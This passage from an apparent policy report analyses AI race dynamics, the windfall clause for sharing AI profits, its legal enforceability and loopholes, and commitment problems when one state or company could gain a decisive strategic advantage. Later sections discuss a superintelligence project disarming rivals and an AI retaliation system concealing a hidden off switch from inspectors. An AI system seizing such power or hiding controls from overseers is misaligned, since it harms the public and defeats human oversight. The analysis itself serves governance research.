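Finally, sharing the prize makes firms more careful only if they expect the winner to pay, because they decide how many precautions to take before the winner pays anything. Suppose they pledge half the prize, as in the main example, but think there is only an even chance that the winner will honour the pledge. They will then behave as if they had pledged a quarter, and the risk of disaster will fall to about 18% instead of 13%. If the winner did pay in full, the recipients would benefit, but the firms would already have taken the extra risks.

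### What later models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a quite different model. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each always uses 5% of its computing power for safety, so companies compete by moving faster rather than by dropping precautions. Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. The winner takes part of the industry's eventual value as a prize, and all three companies split the rest equally.

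In Gan's main case, the prize is half of the industry's value. The three companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize is only a quarter of the industry's value, they put about 8% into capability research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. An agreement to divide half of the prize equally among the companies would have this effect.

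As in the earlier model, giving the same half to the public would slow the race less than sharing it with rivals, because sharing with rivals raises what the losers receive. If the companies placed no value on the gift to the public, the remaining prize would still be a third of what they were competing over. In that case, Gan's figures imply a catastrophe risk between 53% and 66%.

In Gan's model, even complete sharing reduces risk less than a speed limit would. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12%, but a common limit on how fast all three companies could go would reduce it to 6%. The results differ because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and sharing the prize doesn't change that.

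These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the effect of a head start on the prize to the strength that makes companies race at the assumed speed. When the starting risk is 25%, the contest for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the gap in danger between the race and the common limit, compared with 65% in the main case.

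Gan compares sharing the prize with safety requirements. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits and internal controls that six companies signed in September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged. Sharing the prize would give companies less reason to go faster.

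Two other economic models support parts of the argument. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that having more firms shifts resources towards speed, and that above a certain number, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that the advantage of being first can make companies release AI too early. But under other conditions, companies hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experiments without paying for them. A generous share for the losers might make waiting more attractive.

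Some models suggest that companies could restrain themselves without sharing anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their pace of AI development at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, but when it is high, both firms hold back because neither wants to lose everything. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A sharing agreement might help firms in this middle range expect restraint from each other, but smaller rewards for winning would not guarantee it on their own.

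Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. They find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when monitoring is poor and the danger is high, both firms can keep going while each waits for the other to give up first. Each would stop if and only if the other did, but neither can be sure what the other is doing.

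In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. This fits the idea that competition itself encourages recklessness, and it suggests that a guaranteed share would matter most to whoever is losing. But the experiment is indirect evidence for a windfall clause, because it did not test how people respond to a promised share.

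### When states race for security

All these calculations assume that the winner can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but governments may want to win mainly so that nobody else can threaten them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the usual argument for an American race to superintelligence. That argument assumes that states care above all about survival, and that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. Under these assumptions, a government would not feel much safer if its rival promised to send it money.

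A fearful government may also accept much more danger than a company would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The race model can be used to estimate roughly how little a pledge to share money might reduce the risk here. Suppose two states each see the other's victory as just as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 1, and the maximum capability is again 2. Without an agreement, the risk of disaster is about 42%. If only a fifth of the prize is money and the rest is military dominance, which the winner will not give up, the risk falls only to about 36% even when both states pledge all the money to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2.

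Katzke and Futerman argue that states need a different remedy, and recommend systems for verifying that no country has a secret superintelligence project. They reason that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country would threaten the country that built it too, if that country lost control of it. A race could also provoke a rival to attack before the project was finished, and a successful project could give whoever ran it enough power to end democracy at home. A well-informed state that wanted to survive would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it believed that its rival was going to. They call this a trust dilemma, in which neither side needs payment to prefer restraint but each needs to know that the other is holding back.

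States may not be in a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both pause if they fear a catastrophe enough. If they fear it less, they could be in a trust dilemma, where both would rather pause together than race together. Racing could also be the only stable outcome, which is most likely when the two are almost level. Or the leader could pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Verification could solve the trust dilemma, but it would not persuade a state to pause if it wanted to race even after learning that its rival had stopped.

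Reducing the winner's advantage could help with the others. In the same model, the smaller that advantage is, the less states need to fear catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable. A sharing agreement between rivals could reduce the advantage if it protected what the loser feared losing. The sovereignty guarantee that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose is one example. The United States and China could also give each other access to the same AI systems, so that neither could use them to dominate the other. Either promise would address the security motive, which a payment could not. But a state would have to trust its rival to keep the promise after gaining the power to break it, and a state that already had that much trust would have had less reason to race.

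## A contract that costs a company little today: the windfall clause

Companies can make more credible promises than states, because a court can force them to pay. The windfall clause relies on this, since the recipient can sue if the money doesn't arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause, and offered their terms as a starting point for others to improve.

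### What a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profit |
|---|---|---|
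| Up to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 47% |

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect the world economy to produce $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

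The thresholds are shares of world output, so they rise if AI makes the whole economy grow. In an economy of $120 trillion, roughly the size of today's, the same $5 trillion would be a much larger share, and the company would owe about $771 billion.

The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. A company with windfall profits would pay something like a second corporate tax. But before tax, it would keep at least half of every extra dollar of profit, and its total payment would never jump, so it would have little reason to hold its profits down.

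O'Keefe and colleagues report that Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output in 2018, and that Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%. They found no company in history that had reached 1%. In a $120 trillion economy, payments would begin at $120 billion of profit, and the 20% rate would apply from $1.2 trillion. The most profitable technology companies now earn more than $100 billion a year before tax, so they are around or above the first threshold but far below the second. A company earning $200 billion would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit.

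A company that has made these small early payments for several years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The payments also test whether the arrangement works, and they give the recipient a reason to set up an organisation while there is too little money to fight over. These benefits depend on profits growing gradually, because a company that went from the first bracket to the third within a year or two would have almost no record of paying.

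O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle who should get the money. They sketch a fund run by experts that pays for the most effective projects, a trust that benefits every living person equally, and a fund that uses AI for development goals. Divided equally among ten billion people, the $488 billion would come to about $49 each per year. That would matter to someone in extreme poverty, but it would not replace a lost wage in a rich country. The clause could support people who lose their jobs to AI only if the money went to them rather than to everyone equally, or if profits were far larger than in the example.

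### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing by supposing that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what investors in internet software companies expect to earn, and get an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

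Their figure is somewhat too low, because they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which reduces distant payments less. With the first payment 41 years away, the expected cost is then

$$0.01 \times \frac{\$488.12\text{ billion}}{0.1 \times 1.1^{40}} \approx \$1.08\text{ billion}.$$

This is still a modest sum for a large technology company, but it depends heavily on the chance of success and on how soon the windfall arrives. The table shows how the sum changes with both when the yearly payment stays the same.

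| Years until the first payment | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 20 | $8.0 billion | $80 billion |
| 10 | $20.7 billion | $207 billion |

A company that takes its own prospects seriously could therefore face a cost two hundred times higher than the one in the original example. But the same chance of a windfall would also make the company worth far more to its shareholders. The clause takes just under a tenth of the windfall in this example, whatever the odds and the date. If half of a company's value came from the chance of such a windfall, signing would reduce its value by roughly 5%.

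Signing may not affect a company's accounts at first. In *FHI Report* (2020), an online discussion of the proposal, one participant said they had asked accountants how the promise would be treated. The accountants thought international accounting rules would probably class it as a remote contingent liability, which a company need not disclose. The company would have to disclose it once a windfall was no longer a remote possibility, and by then investors might be paying much more attention.

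O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public could gain a lot from a clause that costs a company little to sign, because shareholders discount distant money heavily, while the public has no such reason to discount the good it does. In their example, there is a 1% chance of $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, so the public can expect an average of $4.9 billion a year. That is worth only about $1 billion to an investor in 2019, but a person cured of malaria with the money in 2060 benefits as much as a person cured today. They also hope that knowing about the clause would make people less anxious about AI, even if no company ever had to pay.

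The promise will become expensive for a company that pulls ahead and expects a windfall, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking".

### Why American law probably allows it

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Courts there usually defer to directors' business decisions, and this includes donations because a gift can benefit the company by creating goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the limit on tax deductions for a company's donations, which is 10% of its taxable income for the year.

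The $5 trillion example stays just within this guide, but a company at the top of the third bracket would owe 18% of its profit. The one Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, suggests that gifts above 10% may be allowed. The court approved a settlement that included donations to a museum, although one side valued them at 15% to 17% of the company's net income. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case of an American court striking down a company's charitable gift.

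Their main argument is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. One valuation that year put the company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used the options in 2012 and 2013. That would have been an absurd salary in 2005, but nobody knew then that the company would grow so much, and the options were probably a reasonable reward at the time.

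Shareholders would also have to object early, because they generally have three years from the day the company signs to bring this kind of claim. A Delaware court has ruled that carrying out an old contract does not restart that period. Even if a court heard a late challenge, it would be reluctant to take away money that the contract had promised to an innocent recipient.

This defence is strongest when a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, so a leading company could lose this defence at about the same time as it becomes unwilling to sign. They also warn that a court might depart from precedent for a contract this unusual.

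Other countries have different rules. India requires companies above a certain size to donate at least 2% of their profits, according to John Bridge, a law student who began a series of posts in 2022 on the clause in seven other jurisdictions. The clause would be harder to enforce in England. An American court can enforce a charitable promise because somebody relied on it, but an English court generally requires the recipient to have given something in return. In the United States, a one-dollar payment or some publicity for the company could count, so a carefully drafted contract would include such an exchange wherever the company was based.

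### What the company gets in return

A company has to expect some benefit from signing, both to satisfy the law and to want to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause could win over customers and help with recruitment, since many AI researchers prefer to work for companies they consider responsible. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. AI companies would probably save much less by signing, because a promise that is unlikely ever to lead to a payment is weaker evidence of good character than years of responsible conduct.

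Protection from governments may be a better reason. If one company became enormously rich while millions of people lost their jobs, it could expect heavy taxes or even nationalisation. A government might leave the company alone if it had already promised to share, and other countries that expected payments might object to a seizure. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

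The company would get these benefits from the day it signed, while any large payments would come much later. But the benefits depend on people believing that the company will pay. They may also go mainly to the person who signs. Larks, a forum writer with five years' experience as an equity analyst, points out in *FHI Report* that a chief executive might agree to the clause for the good press, even if it was a bad deal for the company.

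### Ways to avoid paying

A company that owed $488 billion a year would have a strong reason to look for a way out, such as moving its profits to a subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues say the parent company should sign, and the clause should count profits earned anywhere by any company the parent controls. Multinationals can often delay tax by keeping profits abroad, but a contract can cover foreign profits from the start.

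A company might instead hand the money to its shareholders before the recipient could collect it. It can't legally do this through dividends, because it may pay those only from what is left after its debts, which would include what it owes under the clause. A reader of Bridge's series suggested a subtler method, buying assets from the shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge thought this would be a clear case of bad faith, since shareholders are unlikely to own anything worth a thousandth of world output.

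Selling the AI itself is harder to prevent, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take its share of that too. Suppose a company owns a system worth $30 trillion, and the clause will leave its shareholders with only $10 trillion of that. If the company sold the system for $15 trillion to a company that has not signed, its shareholders would not keep the full $15 trillion. They would gain only if the buyer paid more than the system was worth to the seller. A sale is even less attractive because the brackets apply to each year's profit, so receiving everything in one year would push more of it into the 50% bracket.

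This answer works if the price reflects what the system is worth. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge describes a sale that happens before anyone else understands the value. A large shareholder believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell the division cheaply to a second company that has not signed the clause, in exchange for shares in that company. The first company then passes these shares to its own shareholders. The recorded profit is too small to trigger a large payment. If the division succeeds, the first company's shareholders collect much of the windfall through their new shares.

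The recipient could sue, but it would have to prove what the division was worth on the day of the sale, that the seller had broken its obligations deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. A buyer that knew nothing about the division's prospects could keep it.

### What a court would award

Even if the recipient won in court, it might not receive what the company had promised. In English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which is money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chances and ignores any that are no more than "remote speculation". Bridge fears that a claim to a share of 1% of world output would sound like speculation until shortly before the windfall arrived.

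Suppose a company breaks the agreement ten years before its first payment of $488 billion would fall due. Its private research suggests an 80% chance of a windfall, so keeping the promise would cost it about $1.66 trillion in present value. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $20.7 billion in damages, and one who dismissed the possibility would award nothing. A low estimate would therefore make the clause cheap to break as well as cheap to sign. Lawyers call it efficient breach when breaking a contract and paying damages costs less than keeping it.

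The clause is much less secure against a company that sees the windfall coming and breaks the agreement early than against one that earns the windfall and then refuses to pay. Bridge accepts that a judge is unlikely to be sceptical once the profits are in the company's accounts, and sees no similar difficulty in claiming overdue payments. So the clause may be quite secure once the windfall has arrived, at least while courts still have power over the company.

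A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts reserve this remedy for cases where damages would be inadequate, and they may find damages adequate for a promise to pay money. They will not order it if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer.

Bridge suggests several improvements, most of which have weaknesses. The contract could let a panel of AI experts set the damages, but the company would try to appoint sceptics and would still know more than the panel. It could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, which would stop the company from arguing otherwise. Bridge thinks a court would probably reject this as a penalty, because it could require the company to pay billions over profits that might never exist.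 The most promising change may be to promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that the recipient can't buy elsewhere.

He concludes that a well-advised company could still escape, and that supporters should have much less confidence in the clause. He was a student writing about English law, and he recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion. American law helps the recipient in some ways, such as by requiring both sides to carry out a contract in good faith. But courts in many countries calculate damages in a broadly similar way, so choosing another country's law may not solve the problem.

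Companies may also have reasons to keep their promise beyond the damages they would owe. If they broke it, they would lose the goodwill they signed it to gain. Bova and colleagues consider early pledges credible because firms in their race model usually still want the clause after learning more about their competitors. This gives some protection during the race, when Bridge's early breach would happen, but none after a company has won.

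The AI researcher Jan Leike makes a broader objection in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, which he wrote in 2020 and O'Keefe posted in 2022. Drafting the contract now would perhaps cost $10 million, but a company that later earned $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion looking for a loophole, a million times as much. Leike doubts that courts have ever dealt with such an imbalance. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 on their defence over ten years. The campaigners lost even though McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

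Leike says his figures are made up, and the brackets would reduce the temptation. In the $268 trillion economy, a company earning $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion, but that is still 170,000 times the drafting budget. A better reply, from a reader, is that extra legal spending eventually stops helping, because even the best lawyers can do only so much when the contract is clear and the facts are against their client. The recipient could also have more than the original budget to draw on. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in court. A single well-organised recipient would also help, because it would have far more reason to sue than millions of people who were each owed a few dollars.

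### Investors who prefer a company that has not signed

The clause could also weaken the companies that adopt it. An investor choosing between two similar companies will prefer the one that keeps all its profits, so money could flow to rivals that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem proves unavoidable. They suggest reducing it by paying the recipient in shares and giving new investors a stronger claim to the profits.

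Larks argues in *FHI Report* that this would change very little. A company that owes shares can pay for them by buying back others with cash, and one that owes cash can raise it by issuing shares. A stronger claim normally means being paid first in a bankruptcy, but a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause. Exempting new investors' shares completely would reassure them, but it would also give the company another way to escape the clause. A start-up could sign, raise all its later money through exempt shares, and use some of it to buy back the original ones until the clause covered almost nothing. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing a special class of low-value shares at signing and holding them in trust. These would rank behind all other shares, so new investors would know from the beginning what they were buying.

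Larks also worries that the clause would discourage useful investment. A project that earns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a corporate tax of about 25% and a clause payment of 50%, which is too little for a risky project. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation to some extent, but argued that the benefits probably outweigh this. If every competitor signs, slower investment may be welcome, because a smaller reward for winning makes the race safer. If only some sign, investors can move their money to the others, which can then keep racing.

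In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks makes the opposite complaint, that the clause could make winning more attractive to the people in charge. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its profits. If the company gives half its profits away, their share falls to 5%, but they may also decide how to spend the donated half on charity. A politically ambitious executive might prefer this and be even more anxious to stop a rival from having the same power.

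O'Keefe and colleagues intend the money to go to a distributor that the company doesn't control, which would largely answer this objection. Larks replies that managers would probably have a lot of say in setting up the distributor. The company could remove most of that influence by naming the recipients in the contract. If every company named the same recipients, executives would also have less reason to fear a rival's charitable spending.

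Larks pointed out that payments depend on profit before tax, so if governments raised taxes steeply after a windfall, a company could owe more in tax and clause payments than its entire profit. Using profit after tax would solve this. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could let a suitable tax replace part of the payment.

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause on these terms, though the evidence is limited. In the discussion of the 2023 post, Larks mentioned knowing of no company that had agreed to such a clause and backed it with a legally binding trust.

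## The case that the winner will have no reason to pay

A court can enforce a windfall clause only while the company has to obey its rulings. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company earning windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers and witnesses to avoid paying. No court can force two great powers to keep a promise to share with each other. Both cases involve a commitment problem, in which a deal fails even though everyone wants it at the outset, because one party will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop that party.

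### What a winner could ignore

States usually keep agreements because they will need partners again and because others can punish them. Forethought argues that neither reason matters to a country that can gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. Sanctions deprive a country of trade, and a bad reputation loses it future deals, but a country that could make everything it needed and disarm everyone else could do without trade or deals.

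According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and take control of resources in space. The project could then choose whether to give any power back. This scenario is speculative, as the essay says, and assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

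A company that was only very rich would find it harder to refuse to pay. If it earned 5% of world output, it would probably still buy chips and electricity from others and rely on the police to protect its data centres, which a government could seize. So the commitment problem is most serious for great powers and for a company strong enough to defy governments.

The winner might also pay because it wants to. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. It would need to care about foreigners only slightly to do this, and it would hardly matter whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring for the public, but much less so for a rival that expects half of everything, since a government that hated its rival might not give it even 0.1%.

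### Why neighbours keep their word

People often share risks without anyone to enforce the arrangement. In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1993) models two people whose incomes vary from year to year, like villagers who help each other with gifts. Whoever is rich this year gives some income to the other because they are sure to be poor again one day and will want help then. If either fails to pay, both stop sharing for good.

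The two farmers on opposite banks of a river fit this model if one bank floods every year, each time with even odds. Splitting the harvest equally gives each farmer a benefit of about 7.91 a year. A dry farmer who refuses to share gets a benefit of 10 this year, but only 7.5 a year on average after that. Let $\beta$ be how much a farmer values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Kocherlakota's condition for keeping the deal is then

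$$\frac{7.91}{1-\beta} \geq 10 + \frac{7.5\,\beta}{1-\beta},$$

which holds if $\beta$ is at least about 0.84. At 0.9, sharing is worth 79.1 and cheating is worth 77.5, so the farmers keep sharing. At 0.8, sharing is worth 39.5 and cheating 40, so the deal fails.

Less patient farmers can still agree to share less. If the dry farmer gives up 20 sacks instead of 37.5, the deal is worth about 40.2 to farmers with a $\beta$ of 0.8, which is just enough to stop them cheating. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds a similar pattern more generally. People who are patient enough do best by sharing their risks fully in the long run, while the best arrangement for less patient people never shares them fully.

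But these arrangements last only because the rich farmer will be poor again. Suppose a farmer who kept all 100 sacks for one year could use them to build a dam that kept his own bank dry forever. He would get a benefit of 10 every year instead of 7.91, so cheating would be worth $10/(1-\beta)$ and sharing only $7.91/(1-\beta)$. Cheating is better for every possible $\beta$, however much he cares about the future, because he will never need his neighbour again.

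Fearon describes two gunslingers in the same position. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk their lives in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again many times doesn't make the promise credible, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

Patience can even make a decisive breach more attractive. Suppose that the 10,000 units in the example of the United States and China are a yearly income, which the two countries have agreed to split evenly. One of them could seize all of it with certainty, but doing so would cut its own income to 1 unit for a year. With logarithmic utility, a government with a $\beta$ of 0.9 would keep the agreement, but a more patient one with a $\beta$ of 0.95 would break it, because the loss lasts only a year and the gain is permanent.

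### When breaking an even split pays

An attempt to take everything may fail, and then risk aversion gives some protection. Suppose that each country has its 5,000 units, and one is considering whether to seize the rest. If it succeeds, it will have 10,000 units, and if it fails, it will be left with 1. With logarithmic utility and a probability of success $q$, the attempt pays when

$$4q > \log_{10}(5{,}000) \approx 3.70, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.925.$$

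The table gives this threshold for the other attitudes to risk. The last column is for a less generous agreement, in which the winner keeps 9,900 units and its rival gets 100.

| How the stronger party values resources | Chance of success needed to break an even split | Chance of success needed to take the rival's last 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 50% | 99.0% |
| Square root | 70% | 99.5% |
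| Logarithm | 92.5% | 99.9% |
| Index of 1.4, as in the American guidelines | 99.2% | 99.99% |

The thresholds above which a government would break an even split are the same as those above which it would refuse to sign one, because it faces the same gamble in both cases. But its chances of success can change after it signs. At even odds, both governments can want the agreement, and neither would try to break it unless it valued every unit equally. If the race continues until one side is certain to win, that side will pass every threshold in the table. Risk aversion deters the stronger side from breaking the agreement only while an attack might fail. Once success is certain, anyone who prefers more to less would choose 10,000 units over 5,000.

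Smaller promises are therefore much easier to keep. A winner that already has 9,900 units would have to risk nearly all of them to seize the last 100, which is very little to gain even if it values every unit equally. With logarithmic utility, leaving the loser 100 units achieves more than half the improvement of an even split, so this may be the better deal to aim for. This calculation covers only resources, but a winner might also attack a surviving rival for fear that it would recover. Taking the last 100 units would then be worth more to the winner than the resources themselves.

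### Why the losing side may not wait

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a party can credibly promise to leave its rival once it becomes stronger. The limit is the total at stake minus what the stronger party would gain by using force. If a dominant country could seize all 10,000 units but would use up 200 of them in doing so, it would gain 9,800, so its rival can count on 200 at most. If the dominant country promised more than that, it would do better to break the promise. If it could disarm its rival without using up any units, the rival could count on nothing.

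A country that expects this may attack before the balance of power shifts. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, that each side has an even chance of winning today, and that each values every unit equally. Fighting now is worth 40% of the total to each, so both would prefer an even split. But one side expects its chance of winning to rise soon to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 72% to that side, so it would accept no less. Its rival would get at most 28%. If the rival is patient, it will prefer to fight now for its 40%, even though a lasting even split would be better for both.

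This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. Before the First World War, Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy anyway, so the promise would have been pointless. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

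Fearon himself doubts that many wars have begun because striking first was so advantageous that no agreement could hold. If it were, rivals with the same weapons should have been fighting all along. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought that attackers had a great advantage, he finds none who concluded that this ruled out an agreement. He thinks it more likely that such advantages leave fewer workable bargains and make other disputes harder to settle. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time, and an intelligence explosion could shift it much faster than railways and conscription did.

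### What a doubtful promise is still worth

An agreement can be worth signing even if the winner may break it. Suppose the winner in the main example has only a 50% chance of honouring an equal split. If each government has logarithmic utility and a 50% chance of winning, it values the agreement as much as a guaranteed 707 units, and no agreement as much as a guaranteed 100. If the winner breaks its word, the loser is no worse off than without a deal.

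That is true only if both sides keep protecting themselves. Suppose one government relies on the agreement and slows its AI programme, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%. Signing then helps it only if the winner is at least 32% likely to pay. This conflicts with the hope that sharing will slow the race. Governments can sign a doubtful agreement at little risk if they keep racing, but they need a fairly reliable one before they can safely slow down.

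### Keeping the two sides level

Two great powers could try to ensure that neither is ever able to win. Forethought suggests that they grow in proportion, so that each keeps roughly its agreed share of resources and power at every stage. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate while it still could. Nine doublings would take both countries from 10 units to about 5,000, and at each step their future would still depend on cooperation, as the farmers' did.

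Forethought gives three conditions for this to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's strength, neither must be able to win with a single breach, and both must care enough about the future. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, so that neither country could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. A similar agreement on AI might leave each side able to disable the other's systems. Forethought cites "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, as one version.

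Equal strength does not secure peace if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose that either country would win 65% of the time if it attacked and 35% if it was attacked, and that war would again destroy a fifth of the total. If both value every unit equally, each needs at least 52% of the total for peace to be worth as much as attacking. Together they need 104%, so no division is safe. Governments with logarithmic utility would be much harder to tempt into attacking, because a 65% chance of success is far below the 92.5% in the main example.

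The greatest weakness of the balance is that one side could upset it in secret. A breakthrough in AI software might leave nothing to see from outside, unlike a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph. The balance also has to last as long as the agreement does. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side would secretly gain a decisive lead, the chance of this not happening in twenty years would be about 36%.

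The two sides could instead make a shorter agreement, perhaps covering only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, with new talks near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

A short agreement gives the parties time to learn, but they also learn who is winning. If one government has a 99% chance of a decisive strategic advantage when renegotiation begins, it will refuse anything below about 9,120 units. The other can then get at most 880, although it could have secured 5,000 at the start. Both sides would also know when the agreement expires and might race to be stronger by that date, which could make the agreement collapse early. So it seems better to renegotiate the details in stages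 but make the guarantee of survival permanent.

### Building something that enforces the terms

AI might let a government bind itself in ways that it cannot today. Forethought suggests that each side could authorize AI systems to retaliate against a breach, even if retaliation would by then serve no purpose. This would resemble "Dead Hand", a system for making nuclear retaliation certain, but the AI could match its response to the size of the breach. A government could also build systems that would damage its own country if it broke the agreement.

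These systems would not have to be very reliable to deter a risk-averse government from breaking the agreement. With logarithmic utility, a country that was otherwise certain of taking all 10,000 units would keep to an even split if the attempt carried a 7.5% chance of ruin. The chance would have to be about 30% with square-root utility, and 50% for a country that valued every unit equally.

But each government would have to know what the other's system would do. A country could show inspectors an AI that appeared to punish cheating while keeping a hidden way to switch it off. Retaliation also requires weapons that still work, and a winner that could disarm its rival's soldiers could presumably disarm its machines too. A system that punishes its own country wouldn't depend on the rival's weapons, but the winner would have a strong reason to use its new abilities to remove that system.

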